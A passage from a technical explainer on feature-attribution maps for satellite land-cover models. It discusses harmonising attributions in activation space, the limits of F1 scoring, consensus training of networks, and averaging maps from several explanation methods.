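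The F1 score is the best evidence against this objection because it is measured against true land cover, which doesn't depend on any attribution method. Harmonisation could have made the maps more alike but wrong. The improvement in F1 suggests that averaging removed more noise than information.

Scoring attribution maps against true land cover also has limits because, like object outlines in photographs, land cover doesn't show which pixels the model used. If a model recognises wetlands by the forest edge around them, a faithful map highlights the edge and scores badly against the true wetland area. The activation map can also improve the score even if the attributions are no better, because a layer that separates land cover types well gives every harmonised map accurate borders.

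The score itself can hide failures. F1 combines correct pixels, false alarms and misses:

F1 = 2 · correct / (2 · correct + false alarms + missed)

The micro version adds up the pixels of all classes first, so common classes dominate. Suppose forest covers 9,000 pixels and wetland 1,000. A set of maps that marks 8,100 of the forest pixels and none of the wetland, with no false alarms, scores 16,200 / (16,200 + 1,900), or about 0.90. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* also warns that localisation measures are unreliable for classes that cover a large area, because a map can easily hit them by accident.

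### Context effects lost in the average

Averaging removes real effects of context along with the noise. In the earlier example of redundant wetlands, Integrated Gradients gives a lone wetland 1 and each of twenty wetlands 0.05. If the training set contains equally many scenes of each kind, the average of the image means is 0.525, and harmonisation gives this value to every wetland. A threshold of 0.5 then marks all of them, which is what an office needs to map the kinds of land that the model associates with protection. But in the scene with twenty wetlands, the attributions add up to 10.5 although the score is only 1. The map no longer satisfies completeness, and it can't show whether the score depends on any particular wetland.

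Opposite effects are worse, because they can cancel. If bare soil raises the score by 0.3 beside a glacier and lowers it by 0.3 beside a field, its average effect is 0. The harmonised map would show bare soil as neutral everywhere, even though it changes the score in both scenes.

The 2022 study offers some evidence that this is rare in the Fennoscandia model. When Stomberg and colleagues hid the activations of one cell in many images, nearly all the changes in the score had the same sign. Where the average was close to zero, the individual changes were usually small too. The ResNet-18 result shows that other networks may not behave this way.

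Users can check for the problem by storing the standard deviation of the image means in each cell along with their average. For the wetlands, the standard deviation would be 0.475, almost as large as the average of 0.525. A second map showing the standard deviations would show where the average is a poor guide to individual scenes.

Stomberg and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off: "We do not explain the model's behavior for single input images". Anyone justifying a decision about one site should therefore use the original attributions or test the change directly.

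### More channels and other architectures

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of channels. At 20 intervals per axis, three channels need 8,000 cells, four need 160,000 and ten need about 10 trillion. With ten channels, the 1.25 billion training pixels would leave almost every cell empty. A network with 128 channels, like the small teaching network described at the start, would need about 10¹⁶⁶ cells.

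Three channels were enough to separate protected from human-influenced land, and two did almost as well. A model with dozens of land cover classes may need more channels. Grouping similar activations into a few thousand clusters would avoid the empty cells, since clusters form only where there are data. The results would then depend on how the clustering measures similarity.

Harmonisation also assumes that a pattern's activation depends only on its immediate surroundings. This holds for the U-Net, except at the edges of the image. In a vision transformer, attention spans the whole image, so identical wetlands in two scenes may end up in different cells. Stomberg and colleagues suggest adding attention to the U-Net to map fine objects such as roads more precisely, but this could weaken the consistency harmonisation relies on.

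### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Another approach is to change the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained networks to be accurate and to get similar attributions from two methods at the same time:

total loss = (1 − λ) · classification loss + λ · disagreement between two methods

The disagreement term compares attributions from the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, combining their rank correlation and their ordinary correlation. It uses these two methods because training requires attributions that can be differentiated. The plain gradient is the model's slope at the input, and Integrated Gradients uses the average slope along the path from a baseline to that input. Training the two to match therefore pushes the model towards a constant slope.

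They tested this on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each, using small networks. On one, a dataset of California house prices, they measured how often two methods ranked a pair of features in the same order. Agreement rose from 87% to 96% between the gradient and Integrated Gradients, and from 56% to 79% between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in training.

The table shows the cost in accuracy when both parts of the loss had equal weight (λ = 0.5).

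| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Consensus training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

On the California data, the network lost about half of its advantage over a linear model. When the disagreement term used only the ordinary correlation, the network's accuracy there fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's.

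Better agreement does not help if the attributions become uninformative, so Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often at least one random feature ranked in the top five. Across three datasets and six methods, training for agreement made this less common in 12 of 18 cases and more common in five, all on the California data. On that data, the rate for SHAP rose from 8.7% to 20.4%, still well below the 98.5% expected by chance. On the banking data, the rate for SmoothGrad fell from 43.1% to 0.1%. Training for agreement did not generally make the explanations worse, but the California results show that two methods can agree more while one of them becomes less reliable.

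The trained networks also became closer to linear. This can't fully explain the gain in agreement, because a standard penalty on large weights made networks similarly linear but barely improved agreement.

For satellite maps, this approach has two drawbacks. Like the training on image quarters described earlier, it explains a new model instead of the one already in use. Its loss also depends only on correlations within each case, which ignore scale, so a forest could get an attribution of 0.8 in one scene and 0.08 in another while the two methods agreed perfectly in both. Harmonisation was designed for that problem and leaves the trained model unchanged.

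### Averaging the maps of several methods

It is simpler to keep the model and average the maps of several methods. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, prove what such an average can guarantee. For error measures based on squared differences:

error of the average map = average error of the single maps − spread of the single maps around the average

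The average map and the mean error use the same weights. Suppose two maps predict that removing a region lowers the score by 0.2 and 0.8, and the true drop is 0.5. Each map has a squared error of 0.09, and their average has none. If the true drop is 0.2, the maps' errors are 0 and 0.36, and the average map's error is 0.09. This is lower than the mean error of 0.18 but higher than the first map's error.

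This also happened in their experiments on photographs. For each network, they averaged the maps from seven methods and measured how well the averaged map predicted changes in the score when they blurred random pixels. Lower values in the table are better. DeiT and Swin are vision transformers.

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Optimised weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 (SmoothGrad) | 2.661 | 2.390 |
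| ResNet18 | 2.916 (SmoothGrad) | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 (Grad-CAM) | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT | 0.385 (Grad-CAM) | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Swin | 0.367 (SmoothGrad) | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The plain average did worse than the best single method on every network, though often only slightly. It is still a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which method is best. The optimised version, which fits new weights to each image by minimising the error on 50 altered copies, did best throughout. The test favours it by measuring the same kind of error, though on different altered copies. On ResNet18, it also did best when the test replaced pixels with zeros or the average colour instead of blurring them.

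Decker and colleagues warn that averaging does not remove a weakness shared by all the methods. They also optimised the weights for stability under small changes to the image. In that test, guided backpropagation was the most stable single method on three of the five networks, even though it fails the random-weights test described earlier. Optimising for stability alone can therefore favour a map that reveals little about the model.

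The changing weights are the main problem for comparing scenes. A single method's weight often varied between images across almost the full range from 0 to 1. A wetland's attribution could therefore be mostly a Grad-CAM value in one scene and mostly a SmoothGrad value in the next.

Putting the maps on a common scale before averaging can cause a similar problem. *MESD* (2026), which measures whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people, divides each method's attributions by the sum of their absolute values before mixing them. On images, this would make a wetland's value depend on the rest of its scene, as other kinds of per-image scaling do. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) averages the rankings of DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and LRP, and lowers a feature's rank if the methods disagree about its sign. This makes sense for deciding which features matter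 in one case, but ranks contain no amounts to compare between cases. Mahlau and Nolde (2022), in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, also account for the variance between maps at each pixel.

Stomberg and colleagues (2023) propose harmonising each method and then averaging the methods within the activation space. To keep the result comparable across scenes, a user could divide each method's cell averages by a fixed number calculated from the whole training set. Every forest with the same activation would then get the same combined value. But no combination of methods can separate features that the U-Net has already merged. If peat fields and wetlands share a cell, each harmonised method gives them both the same value, so their combined values are also the same.
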